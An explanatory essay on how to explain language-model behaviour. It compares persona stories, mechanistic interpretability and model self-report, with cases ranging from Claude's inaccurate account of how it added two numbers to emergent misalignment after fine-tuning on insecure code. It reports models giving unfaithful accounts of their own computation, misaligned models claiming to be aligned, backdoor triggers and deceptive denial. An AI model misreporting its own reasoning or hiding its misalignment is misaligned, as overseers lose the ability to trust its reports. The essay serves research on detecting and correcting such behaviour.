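# Narrative and mechanistic explanations of AI behaviour and the reliability of model self-report

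## One behaviour, three kinds of explanation

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training sets billions of numbers inside it. Developers don't write the procedures it follows, and nobody knows in advance what they will be, so people have to explain the model's behaviour afterwards. Some describe the model as a character with motives, others trace the computation inside it, and many ask the model itself. These explanations often differ, and researchers have begun to work out how to check them against each other.

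In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's lightweight commercial models, to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it said it had added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3+5+1=9). The researchers had also traced much of the computation behind the answer, and found that the model had used a different method, roughly estimating the total while looking up the last digit in parallel.

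### Inside the model

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numbers or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron, in which units called neurons work on each position separately. The list at one layer and one position is called an activation. After the last layer, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each run is called a forward pass. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote 95 without writing out any steps, so any adding it did happened inside the layers.

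Activations are hard to read directly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate the neurons using 30 million units called features, very few of which are active at once. A feature is a pattern in the activations that responds to some recognisable property of the text, such as a number ending in 6. Here the word always means the pattern inside the model, though people also use it for the property itself. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) trace that second use to a confusion between a symbol and what it stands for.

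How best to divide a network into such pieces is still an open question. Lindsey and colleagues call their own notion of a feature fuzzy. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary neurons do as well as features learned by a separate network on one common measure, how few units are needed to describe the model's behaviour.

### Two paths to 95

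The estimate starts with features that respond to the approximate size of each number. These activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. On the other path, features for the last digits, 6 and 9, activate a feature for the pair, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and the two results together push the model towards that answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on the method, describes another path of intermediate precision, so even "an estimate and a lookup" is a simplification.

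The researchers worked this out from an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which. They drew one graph for the bare sum and another for the 95 in the conversation, and found the same set of features in both. This suggests that the model added the same way in the chat it was later asked about as it did when given the sum alone.

Why should there be a lookup at all? Ameisen and colleagues give a reason that comes from the arithmetic of the network. A feature adds up what it receives about each of the two numbers and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Write f(a, b) for that total when the numbers are a and b. Since it is a contribution from a plus a contribution from b, it follows that

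f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4).

Suppose a feature adds a contribution from each digit and is active when the total passes a threshold. To be active whenever the answer is 5, it must respond to both 1+4 and 2+3. But 1+3 and 2+4 use the same digits in the same positions, so their combined total is the same, and at least one of them must also pass the threshold. The feature would then respond to a sum that isn't 5. A feature of this kind therefore can't get from two digits to their sum in one step. Other features have to recognise particular pairs first, as the feature for 6 and 9 does.

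The same feature is also active in text without a plus sign. In one academic citation, the model had to supply the year in which volume 36 of a journal appeared. The journal was founded in 1960, so the answer was 1959 + 36, or 1995, and the feature for 6 and 9 was active. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The model evidently uses this lookup in many places, but it did not mention the lookup in its reply about carrying.

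### Learning to add and learning to explain

Developers train a model in two main phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of books, web pages, code and conversations. In post-training, developers adjust it on dialogues between a user and an assistant so that the assistant's replies are closer to what the developers want. Prediction alone can teach a good deal of mathematics. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that a model cannot continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 without some grasp of the written method.

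But sums appear in text in more than one form. A table or an invoice may give only the numbers and the total, so the model must produce the total with no working to imitate. Training strengthens whatever internal computation makes the right digits more likely. A textbook spells out the carrying, and a model that predicts textbooks well learns to write "carried the 1" at the right moment. Learning to predict either kind of text doesn't require the sentence about carrying to match how the model itself computes the sum.

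Lindsey and colleagues offer roughly that explanation for the mismatch. They say the model learns to explain by simulating the explanations in its training data, and learns to add by a separate process. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, says more cautiously that this "may" be the reason. The caution is fair, because nobody in this work removed the schoolbook explanations from the training data to see whether the reply changed.

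The model's account of the sum may also not match how it got the answer, because it produced the account in later forward passes, after it had written 95. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) argues that nothing guarantees that this later computation uses the activations that led to the answer. The model could build a believable story from the question and the answer alone, which is very easy for a two-digit sum. Finding traces of the estimate still present during the explanation would do little to rule this out, since information can be present in an activation without affecting what the model writes.

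### Narrative, mechanism, self-report and training

A narrative explanation accounts for behaviour in terms of characters, motives, beliefs or metaphors. It is also called a symbolic explanation, where "symbolic" refers to metaphor and story, not to symbolic AI, the older tradition of programming machines with explicit rules. The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues is a leading example. On their account, a language model learns in pre-training to simulate many personas, or characters with stable traits, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, which users then talk to. In the case of the sum, the narrative explanation is that somebody asked a helpful and competent character how it had added two numbers, and it gave the answer such a character would give. This explains the sentence about carrying rather well, but not how the model arrived at 95.

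A mechanistic explanation describes the internal computation that produces the behaviour. Following the philosophy of science, Williams and colleagues define a mechanism as a set of entities and activities "organised to produce or maintain a phenomenon". Such an explanation has a practical advantage over a description of regularities, because someone who knows which parts produce the behaviour can predict what will happen if one of them changes.

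A self-report is anything a model says about its own states, reasons or tendencies, such as "I carried the 1." That statement looks like a mechanistic explanation because it lists steps in order, but it is still text the model wrote, which gave the researchers no more reason to accept it than any other sentence from the model. Other experiments address the separate question of whether a self-report can ever rest on something like introspection.

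None of the three explains where the behaviour came from. A training explanation traces it to the data and rewards that shaped the model, as the contrast between invoices and textbooks does for the sum. But this does not identify the mechanism, because practice on bare totals would favour any procedure that got the digits right. A researcher who knew the training data perfectly would still have to examine the model's internals to learn that it uses an estimate and a lookup.

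Researchers call an explanation faithful if it names what actually produced the behaviour, and plausible if it sounds right. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) notes that models often give plausible reasons for their decisions, but that these reasons may be unrelated to the computation that produced the decisions. Claude 3.5 Haiku's reply is very plausible, since every step in it is correct arithmetic.

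One can object that this asks too much of the model. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that people who complain that language models cannot explain themselves have confused explaining with tracing a mechanism. People cannot observe their own neurons either, and they too explain themselves at the level of content. The objection is partly right. The reply about carrying is a good justification of why 36+59 is 95, and a child learning addition would get more from it than from the attribution graph. But it can mislead someone who takes it as a report of causes and uses it to predict where the model will go wrong.

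### When two accounts conflict

Two explanations can use entirely different words and both be right. Williams and colleagues give the example of one biologist who studies an organ and another who studies the molecules in its cells, where neither level of description is the only true one. The helpful-character and two-path explanations are compatible in the same way, since the first concerns what the model wrote about the sum and the second concerns how it computed it. Explanations conflict when they predict different results for the same change. If one of them predicts nothing about a change, they do not conflict over it.

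The explanations "it carried the 1" and "it combined an estimate with a lookup" conflict, but it takes some care to find a change that distinguishes them. An ordinary mistake may not distinguish them. If the model had answered 85, either a missed carry or an estimate that was ten too low, with the lookup working normally, would explain it.

Damaging the handling of the last digits is a more informative test. In column addition, the tens digit depends on the ones column because 6+9 is more than ten, so a one is carried. Without the 6, the ones column holds only a 9, nothing is carried, and the answer should fall to 89. If the model makes a separate estimate of the sum, that estimate should survive the damage and keep the answer in the nineties, with only the last digit wrong.

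In an intervention, researchers change an activation to see how this affects the output. Ameisen and colleagues intervened on Claude 3.5 Haiku by setting each chosen group of features to the negative of its normal value.

| Features suppressed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Last digit of 36 (the 6) | Answer became 98; the estimate near 92 stayed mostly intact |
| Last digit of 59 (the 9) | Answer became 91 |
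| Rough size of either number | The estimate weakened; the last-digit path was unaffected |

Both wrong answers stayed in the nineties, as the two-path account predicts. Someone who thinks the model carries could reply that the damaged 6 was behaving like a 9, which gives 39+59=98 with the carry in place. The damaged 9 would then have to behave like a 5 to produce the second result. Both explanations fit the results after the fact, but nobody would have predicted them. The estimate is harder to explain through carrying, because column addition doesn't use a rough total. Suppressing the rough-size features should therefore have made no difference, but it also weakened features for the final sum.

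The exact digits deserve less weight, and Lindsey and colleagues warn against looking for arithmetic patterns in them. If 98 came from adding 9 to itself, then by the same reasoning the second intervention should have given 92. They also chose the example because their method worked on it, and they report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The result also doesn't hold for every model. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds in several open models, which seems closer to the method taught in school. They then tested for carrying in Llama 3 8B. They took the units activity from 347+415, where 7+5 produces a carry, and copied it into the sum 347+231=578. If the carry had moved with the units activity, the answer would have become 582. The model shifted mainly towards 572, so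 if it carries at all, it seems to do so somewhere else. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a search for a "carry the one" signal in a Llama model. The signal appeared to be present in the middle layers, but the match failed completely when the testers switched to randomly chosen pairs of sums.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* describes models as placing numbers on a helix and adding them much as one adds angles on a clock face. A helix has a circular part, which would suit last digits, and a linear part, which would suit rough size, so this account and the two-path account could describe the same process. Distinguishing them would require an intervention for which they predict different results.

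Carrying describes what a model does best in longer sums. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as it added three ten-digit numbers and wrote the result one digit at a time. They found a graded signal in its activations that tracks how much carries over from the columns to the right. For the hundreds digit of 123+392+136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the ones column to 11, which gives 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and rounding down yields a carry of 1. In their account, the model estimates this quantity with some noise, so when the true value is close to a whole number, it can round to the wrong side and get a digit wrong by one. Their evidence comes mostly from reading activations, which is weaker than evidence from changing them. Still, if Qwen3-4B said it had carried the 1, it would be much closer to the truth than Claude 3.5 Haiku was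 with the same words, though it might well have learned them from the same textbooks.

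## Turning a metaphor or story into predictions

Anyone can say that Claude 3.5 Haiku answers like a helpful character without tracing any activations, and that ease is a good reason to distrust such stories. But a story can still be a real explanation if it lets people predict what a model will do in cases they haven't looked at, and if some of those predictions could turn out wrong.

### Explaining without opening the machine

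In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level covers the hardware. For example, a cash register adds because a shop needs a total that doesn't depend on the order of the goods. This computational-level explanation holds whether the register adds in decimal or binary, and whether it uses gears or transistors.

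The explanation that Claude reached 95 through an estimate and a lookup is at the algorithmic level. The claim that a language model writes what a certain character would write is at the computational level and doesn't specify the algorithm. Williams and colleagues point out that research on mechanisms also needs behavioural evidence, because odd results in edge cases and patterns of breakdown are evidence about which algorithm a system uses. Researchers can also use formal methods, such as causal abstraction, to check whether a high-level account fits the underlying computation.

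The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended explanations in terms of beliefs and desires on similar grounds. Someone playing against a chess computer could try to predict its next move from the physics of its chips or the design of its program, but it's far easier to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and to ask what a sensible player would do. Dennett called this the intentional stance. Its predictions are loose. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) remarks that in chess it can usually rule out only ninety percent of the legal moves, though that is a lot for someone who knows nothing about the program.

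For Dennett, a pattern is really in the machine, and not only in the mind of the person predicting, if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit copy. His example is a picture made of 900 black or white dots, which takes 900 bits to send dot by dot. If the dots form black bars with a few stray specks, a much shorter message can give the rule for the bars and list the exceptions. As the specks multiply, the list grows until the message is no shorter than sending every dot.

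A story about a language model can fail in the same way. "It is playing a helpful character" is short, and it is useful if it covers thousands of replies with few exceptions. If every new experiment adds another exception, we have to list the results one by one, and the story only gives the list a name.

### Names that explain nothing

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked colleagues who gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL. A programmer who calls the main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate, and may well be the first person misled by the name. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 and then trying to convince somebody that it does some part of understanding. According to *wishful mnemonics* (2023), Melanie Mitchell later revived the complaint and listed such names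 among the standard fallacies in thinking about AI.

Researchers who study language models usually find a pattern first and name it afterwards, but the name can still mislead them. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes what justifies a name. Its example is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that other researchers had named after the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature is sensitive, because it responds to the bridge in many languages and in pictures. It is also specific, because it reaches its highest activity only for that bridge. Finally, it affects what the model writes. When the researchers held it at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model said it was the bridge.

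All this suggests a procedure for anyone who wants to use a story as an explanation:

1. State the story clearly enough that someone else could apply it to a new case.
2. Find a rival, and a case where the two predict different results.
3. Name the internal variable the story implies, meaning whatever should change inside the model when the behaviour changes.
4. Decide before looking which result would count against the story.

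Sometimes a model's behaviour is enough to test a story about it. In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) argue that claims about how a model responds to different prompts are falsifiable science. One of their examples involves an early version of GPT-4 and a cipher that shifts each letter by a fixed number of places. One might have said that the model understood the cipher because it could decode it. That story predicts that the model can also encode a message, but other researchers found that it had trouble doing so.

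### The persona selection model

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues is a good story to apply this procedure to, because its proponents state it quite precisely. Its central claim is that the traits of the Assistant, the character that post-training refines, largely determine how the finished model behaves. This would explain why a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. Most of the characters in its training data were people, who wear clothes and can make deliveries in person.

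Marks and colleagues credit the idea to earlier writers, including Jacob Andreas, who argued in 2022 that predicting text involves modelling the people who wrote it, and the pseudonymous writer janus, whose essay *Simulators* of the same year separated the network from the characters it simulates. In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed describing chatbots as role-playing, so that people could say what the character believes without claiming that the network believes anything. The persona account keeps this distinction. Marks and colleagues think it is risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the network, but sensible to attribute them to a character in a text the network writes.

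A rule about training makes the account testable. If developers train a model to reply y to the input x, the Assistant should become more like the sort of character who would say y in response to x. For instance, researchers have found that a model trained to use archaic bird names will also state that the United States has 38 states. This fits the rule, because someone who uses those names is more likely to be living in the nineteenth century.

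Marks and colleagues compare this to Bayesian updating, in which evidence shifts the odds between hypotheses. For two candidate characters, one malicious and one helpful, the comparison comes to

odds after training = odds before × P(y | x, malicious) / P(y | x, helpful).

The fraction says how much more likely the malicious character is to give that reply to that input.

### Why insecure code makes a model hostile

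In 2025 Betley and colleagues discovered an effect now known as emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned a language model (trained a finished model further on a small dataset) on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. Afterwards the model praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found such misaligned answers in 20% of replies to eight selected questions and 6% of replies to a set of 48 fixed in advance. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

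The formula covers both results. A helpful character rarely adds a security hole to someone's program unasked, and a malicious one might do so often, so the fraction is well above one and each example moves the odds towards malice. If the user asks for insecure code, either character would supply it, so the fraction is close to one and the odds barely move, even though the code is the same. Developers use this in a technique called inoculation prompting, in which they add a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts and leave it out when people use the model. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which makes the child a better actor rather than a bully.

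The account predicts which way the model will change, but not by how much. Taken literally, its formula predicts far too large a change. If a malicious character were only twice as likely as a non-malicious one to write each example, twenty independent examples would multiply the odds of a malicious character by about a million. Six thousand would make one virtually certain, yet most of the model's answers were not misaligned. Marks and colleagues also consider the literal reading too strong. Other characters fit the same data, such as a sarcastic one or a careless programmer.

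The main rival to the persona story is that training changes the network in whatever directions reduce its errors on insecure code, and some of those directions happen to affect other behaviour too. Nadaf calls this character-free explanation the accumulation account and the persona story the inference account. The differences Nadaf lists include whether the link between bad code and general hostility exists before fine-tuning, and what happens when the same amount of bad data covers more subjects. If the model is drawing a conclusion about a character, bad advice in four fields should be stronger evidence of a bad character than bad advice in one, whereas if the damage is a by-product, spreading the data should weaken it.

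### Looking for the character inside the model

The persona account also implies that something in the model's activations represents the kind of character that is speaking. This representation should exist before the fine-tuning, grow stronger as the model becomes hostile, and change the model's behaviour when researchers alter it.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a simple way to find such a variable. Given a trait such as "evil" and a short definition, a program writes prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite. The average difference between the two sets of activations is the persona vector. The researchers did this for evil, flattery and making things up in two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When they added a vector to the activations, a method called steering, the model showed the matching trait. The "evil"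 vector also tended to become active before an evil reply began, so it was not just a response to nasty words already in the text.

In their most interesting test, they steered the model towards evil while training it on data that would otherwise make it worse. The model then stayed well behaved once they stopped steering, with little or no loss on a common test of knowledge. As with inoculation prompting, the reasoning is that if the researchers supply the bad character themselves, training puts less pressure on the model to learn it.

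Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, started without a trait in mind. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in several fields, from health to car maintenance, and separately on right answers for comparison. Only the wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned. To find out what had changed, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the model's activations into features. They had trained it on some of GPT-4o's pre-training data, and it produced 2.1 million features. They ranked these by how much more active each had become on 44 test questions, steered the model with each of the top 1,000, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

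The strongest was number 10 in the ranking, which they named the "toxic persona" feature. McDermott would have had them go on calling it number 10, and it does rather well without the name:

- In pre-training text it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters.
- Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced replies in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment.
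- The change in its activity separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones without a single error.
- It rose when only 5% of the training data was bad. At that point the misalignment test still gave zero, and misaligned answers appeared only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

The evidence is weaker for what the word "persona" also implies, a single character with consistent traits. Steering with feature 10 made the model recommend more crimes but didn't make it get more facts wrong, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did. Several of the ten features relate to sarcasm, and no fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched any one feature. GPT-4o seems to have picked up a mixture of unpleasant voices that depended on the data. For example, models trained on absurdly bad advice gave more satirical answers than models trained on subtly bad advice.

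The effect was also easy to undo. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps, which reduced misalignment to 0.1%. The same amount of training on good health advice reduced it to 0.5%. This fits the idea that the helpful character was still available, but it would also fit any account in which the first fine-tuning made only a shallow change.

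In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models almost to normal. They also searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. The persona account predicts this, although a document that activates a feature may not have helped create it.

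Nadaf's experiments come closest to testing the account against its rival. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same reply twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the speaker as cautious. Since the reply was identical, the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Across four unrelated fields, these differences lay largely in the same few directions, with 657 times the overlap expected by chance.

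Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while removing these directions from its activations. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to zero, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the untouched model produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four fields also increased misalignment. These results favour the inference account, but a large reservation is that removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour it was being trained on, which left it with nothing to generalise from. The experiments also don't show that the directions come from pre-training, because Nadaf found them in a model that had already been through post-training.

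### The exceptions

A person who gives malicious advice in every field presumably has some idea that they are malicious. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether this holds for models. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data and scored its replies to 350 questions. They then showed it descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled. The table's harmfulness figures are based on the worst of ten replies to each question.

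| Bad training data | Chose the misaligned description | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, medical and extreme sports advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 92% |
| Security advice | 0% | 97% |

Half of the models behaved like villains and identified as villains. The other half always identified as aligned, though they were often just as harmful. When shown one of its own replies next to an invented alternative, the insecure-code model picked its own 97% of the time if that reply was harmless, but only 14% of the time if it was very harmful.

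If we explain a model's denial by saying that a deceitful villain would deny being one, then both admission and denial count as evidence for a villain, and the story no longer predicts anything about self-description. Weckauff and colleagues suggest instead that some datasets strengthen the traits behind harmful behaviour without strengthening those behind self-description. A preliminary look at the activations supports this, since the directions for the two sets of traits were almost unrelated in every model. In Dennett's terms, this is an exception that makes the description longer. "The model has become a malicious character" has to become "the model has become malicious in what it does, and on some datasets also in what it says about itself".

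There are also problems with the explanation of inoculation prompting, though some results suggest that the prompt's meaning matters. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers trained models on data containing a backdoor, a trigger that switches bad behaviour on. A training prompt describing an assistant that is evil only when it sees "an unusual token" stopped the trigger from working later, even though the prompt didn't specify which token it was. Prompts that didn't mention any trigger had much less effect.

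But the right prompt may still bring out the bad behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a test of inoculation on data that lead a model to identify as Hitler. When the training prompt was put back, the inoculated model did so nearly 100% of the time. This is compatible with the persona account, since a model that has learned to play a part on request should play it when asked.

Prompts that don't tell the model to play the part are more of a problem. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) gives a rival explanation, which it credits to Riché and Warncke. If every training example carries the same prompt, the model may tie what it learns to superficial features of that prompt. The behaviour then seems to vanish in testing only because the prompt is missing. The two explanations make different predictions about a prompt such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant." It should make the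 model less evil if the model is playing a character, but it could bring the evil behaviour back if the model has only learned to react to familiar wording.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) includes a test of this kind. The researchers taught a model an invented word for a quarantined setting, used it in the prompts during harmful training, and then tested variations of the prompts. Prompts that negated the setting often still brought out misaligned behaviour, though the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs. This favours the rival explanation, that the model reacts to the wording alone. But replacing the invented word with ordinary English synonyms often worked too, which is hard to explain that way.

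In Nadaf's results, the persona account also failed where it seemed strongest, in its prediction that giving insecure code an educational purpose would protect the model from misalignment. The first step of training on insecure code pushed Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct slightly harder towards misaligned answers than the first step on the same code with an educational purpose. But the difference was only about 7% of the push the two had in common, and a step on harmless chat pushed harder than either. After 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version 4.5 to 8.0%, so the order was, if anything, the reverse of the predicted one. These rates are low and come from one model of modest size.

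### How much of the behaviour belongs to the character

Even if the Assistant is a character, something else in the network might have aims of its own. Marks and colleagues call this the question of exhaustiveness, and they are unsure of the answer. On one view, the network is a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, and the Assistant is a mask that it wears for reasons nobody understands and that it could take off. On the opposite view, the network is like an operating system with no goals of its own, running a simulation in which the Assistant has goals.

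One of their observations seems at first to bear on this. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads meant an easy probability problem, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. In a larger set of such cases, the model before post-training typically gave the outcomes close to even odds. So the Assistant's preferences affected what the model wrote as the user.

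Supporters of the shoggoth view can say that the network itself has acquired these preferences, while supporters of the operating system view can say that the Assistant's traits have leaked into the other characters. Marks and colleagues accept that both explanations work, so the result doesn't decide between them. By the standard of the four-step procedure, the two views are not yet rival explanations here, because neither ruled out any result of the coin flip.

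Their smaller example gives a clearer prediction. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play Alice, a character who knows what happened and lies. Or it might switch, for that topic only, to Bob, who truthfully denies knowing because his knowledge ends in 2020. The replies could be identical, but if researchers had a reliable signal for lying in the activations, it should appear with Alice and not with Bob. In Bob's case no character is dishonest. The deception is in the choice of character, so studying only the characters would miss it.

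### Could the predictions have failed?

Most of the evidence that Marks and colleagues cite was known before they wrote, and the same account could plausibly have explained the opposite results. If training on insecure code had left models friendly, one could have said that most people who write insecure code are careless and mean no harm. A fair reply is that the code only has to be more typical of malicious characters than of helpful ones, so even a small rise in hostility over the original model would fit the account, however rare malice is. Still, someone had to judge which characters the data suggested, and that judgment is easier to get right once the result is known.

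The account can also accommodate behaviour that no human character would show. Language models have answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5 has answered "No" when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, moments after working out that it is. Marks and colleagues attribute such errors to the limits of the author, not the character, much as a novelist who is bad at physics will write a physicist who makes mistakes. This is reasonable, but it means that strange errors can hardly ever count against the account. They do say that text serving some purpose other than portraying the character, such as a coded message hidden in the digits, would count against it.

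Other evidence claimed for the persona account is weaker than it looks. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that models encode emotion equally well before and after post-training, and presents this as direct support. But anyone who thinks post-training changes little inside a network would have predicted the same result, whether or not they explain the model's behaviour through characters. Marks and colleagues themselves warn that features left over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers will keep finding the old ones (a streetlight effect).

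*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) calls the original talk of a "malicious persona" vague, and asks whether the spread from bad code to general hostility would be surprising given the untrained model's representations. That criticism applies more to the early versions of the persona explanation than to the later ones, which name an internal variable and sometimes make predictions that could fail. Nadaf derived one such prediction from the strongest form of the inference account: the network should be able to move along the persona directions with almost no loss of predictive accuracy, which would explain why its character shifts so easily. Measurements showed instead that the persona directions were stiffer than random ones, so that form of the account is wrong, at least for this model.

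*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep characters apart, rather than selecting a worse character. A test that could count more heavily against the selection explanation has been proposed but not run. It would fine-tune the model on harmful data while also training it to keep answering questionnaires in the voices of many different characters as it did before. If the Assistant still turns hostile while the other characters stay distinct, selection can happen without collapse. If the hostility disappears, collapse becomes the better explanation, provided the researchers also confirm that the model learned the harmful task.

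## Tracing a behaviour to rewards and training data

The persona account makes claims about how training shapes a model. To check such a claim about a finished model, developers have to examine the data they trained it on and the answers they rewarded. OpenAI published an investigation of this kind in April 2026, after its models had developed a habit of mentioning goblins.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear signs of the goblin habit to November 2025, when users complained that the newly launched GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. Staff began checking the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few goblins and gremlins asked them to include both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Most of the mentions were in metaphors, and nobody was very alarmed until GPT-5.4 began mentioning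 the creatures far more often.

The models might have picked up the habit from an internet trend. They might also have been following instructions, because ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the system prompt (text placed before the conversation) for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language. Or something in training might have encouraged the habit.

### From the complaints to a reward

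The investigators first looked at where the goblins appeared. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3%, so the ratio of mentions per response was

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 26.7 / 0.34 ≈ 78.

Nerdy responses contained, on average, about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses. OpenAI argues that an internet trend would have spread more evenly. This rules out a trend as the whole explanation, though a trend could still have supplied the word that the Nerdy prompt then elicited.

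The prompt can't be the whole explanation either. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives the change in goblin mentions for each personality between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Mentions rose by 3,881% under Nerdy, to about 40 times the earlier level, and an unchanged prompt can't cause such an increase by itself. They also rose by 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default personality, none of which used the Nerdy prompt. They fell under Efficient and Professional.

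That left training as the possible source. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers to the same task, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called a reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The investigators used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to be higher for answers containing those words in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

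Comparing answers to the same task was a sensible precaution, since tasks about fantasy games might produce both more goblins and higher scores. But the 76.2% is a share of datasets and doesn't measure the size of the advantage. An answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful in other ways too, so the reward may have been for the playfulness and not the word. One could test this by replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the same answer again. The difference hardly affects what the model learns, because training on a rewarded answer makes all of it more likely, including the goblin.

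### How the habit spread

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it doesn't directly explain why the model mentioned goblins without the prompt. The investigators tracked these mentions during training, with and without the prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. They concluded that the habit had transferred from Nerdy training to the rest of the model's behaviour.

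That conclusion is plausible, but two curves that rise together could also have a common cause. The ChatGPT figures don't fit it very well either, since the rise under the default personality was 64%, far below 3,881%. The curves come from samples taken during training and the ChatGPT figures from traffic on two released models, so they need not agree. Still, the gap suggests that much less of the habit reached ordinary users than the training curves alone would imply.

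OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Training rewards a playful style, some of the rewarded answers contain goblins, and the model writes more of them. Developers then reuse the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the answers it is given, and the habit gets stronger. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and also a surplus of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

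The search shows that the habit could have spread through reused answers, but not how much of it spread that way. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality and still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4, as one would expect if it had learned the habit from reused answers. But its training began before anyone identified the reward, so the reward may have reinforced the habit directly.

The audit also doesn't explain why a playful GPT model would mention goblins rather than wizards before being rewarded for it. Reinforcement learning strengthens things a model already writes occasionally. The company says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

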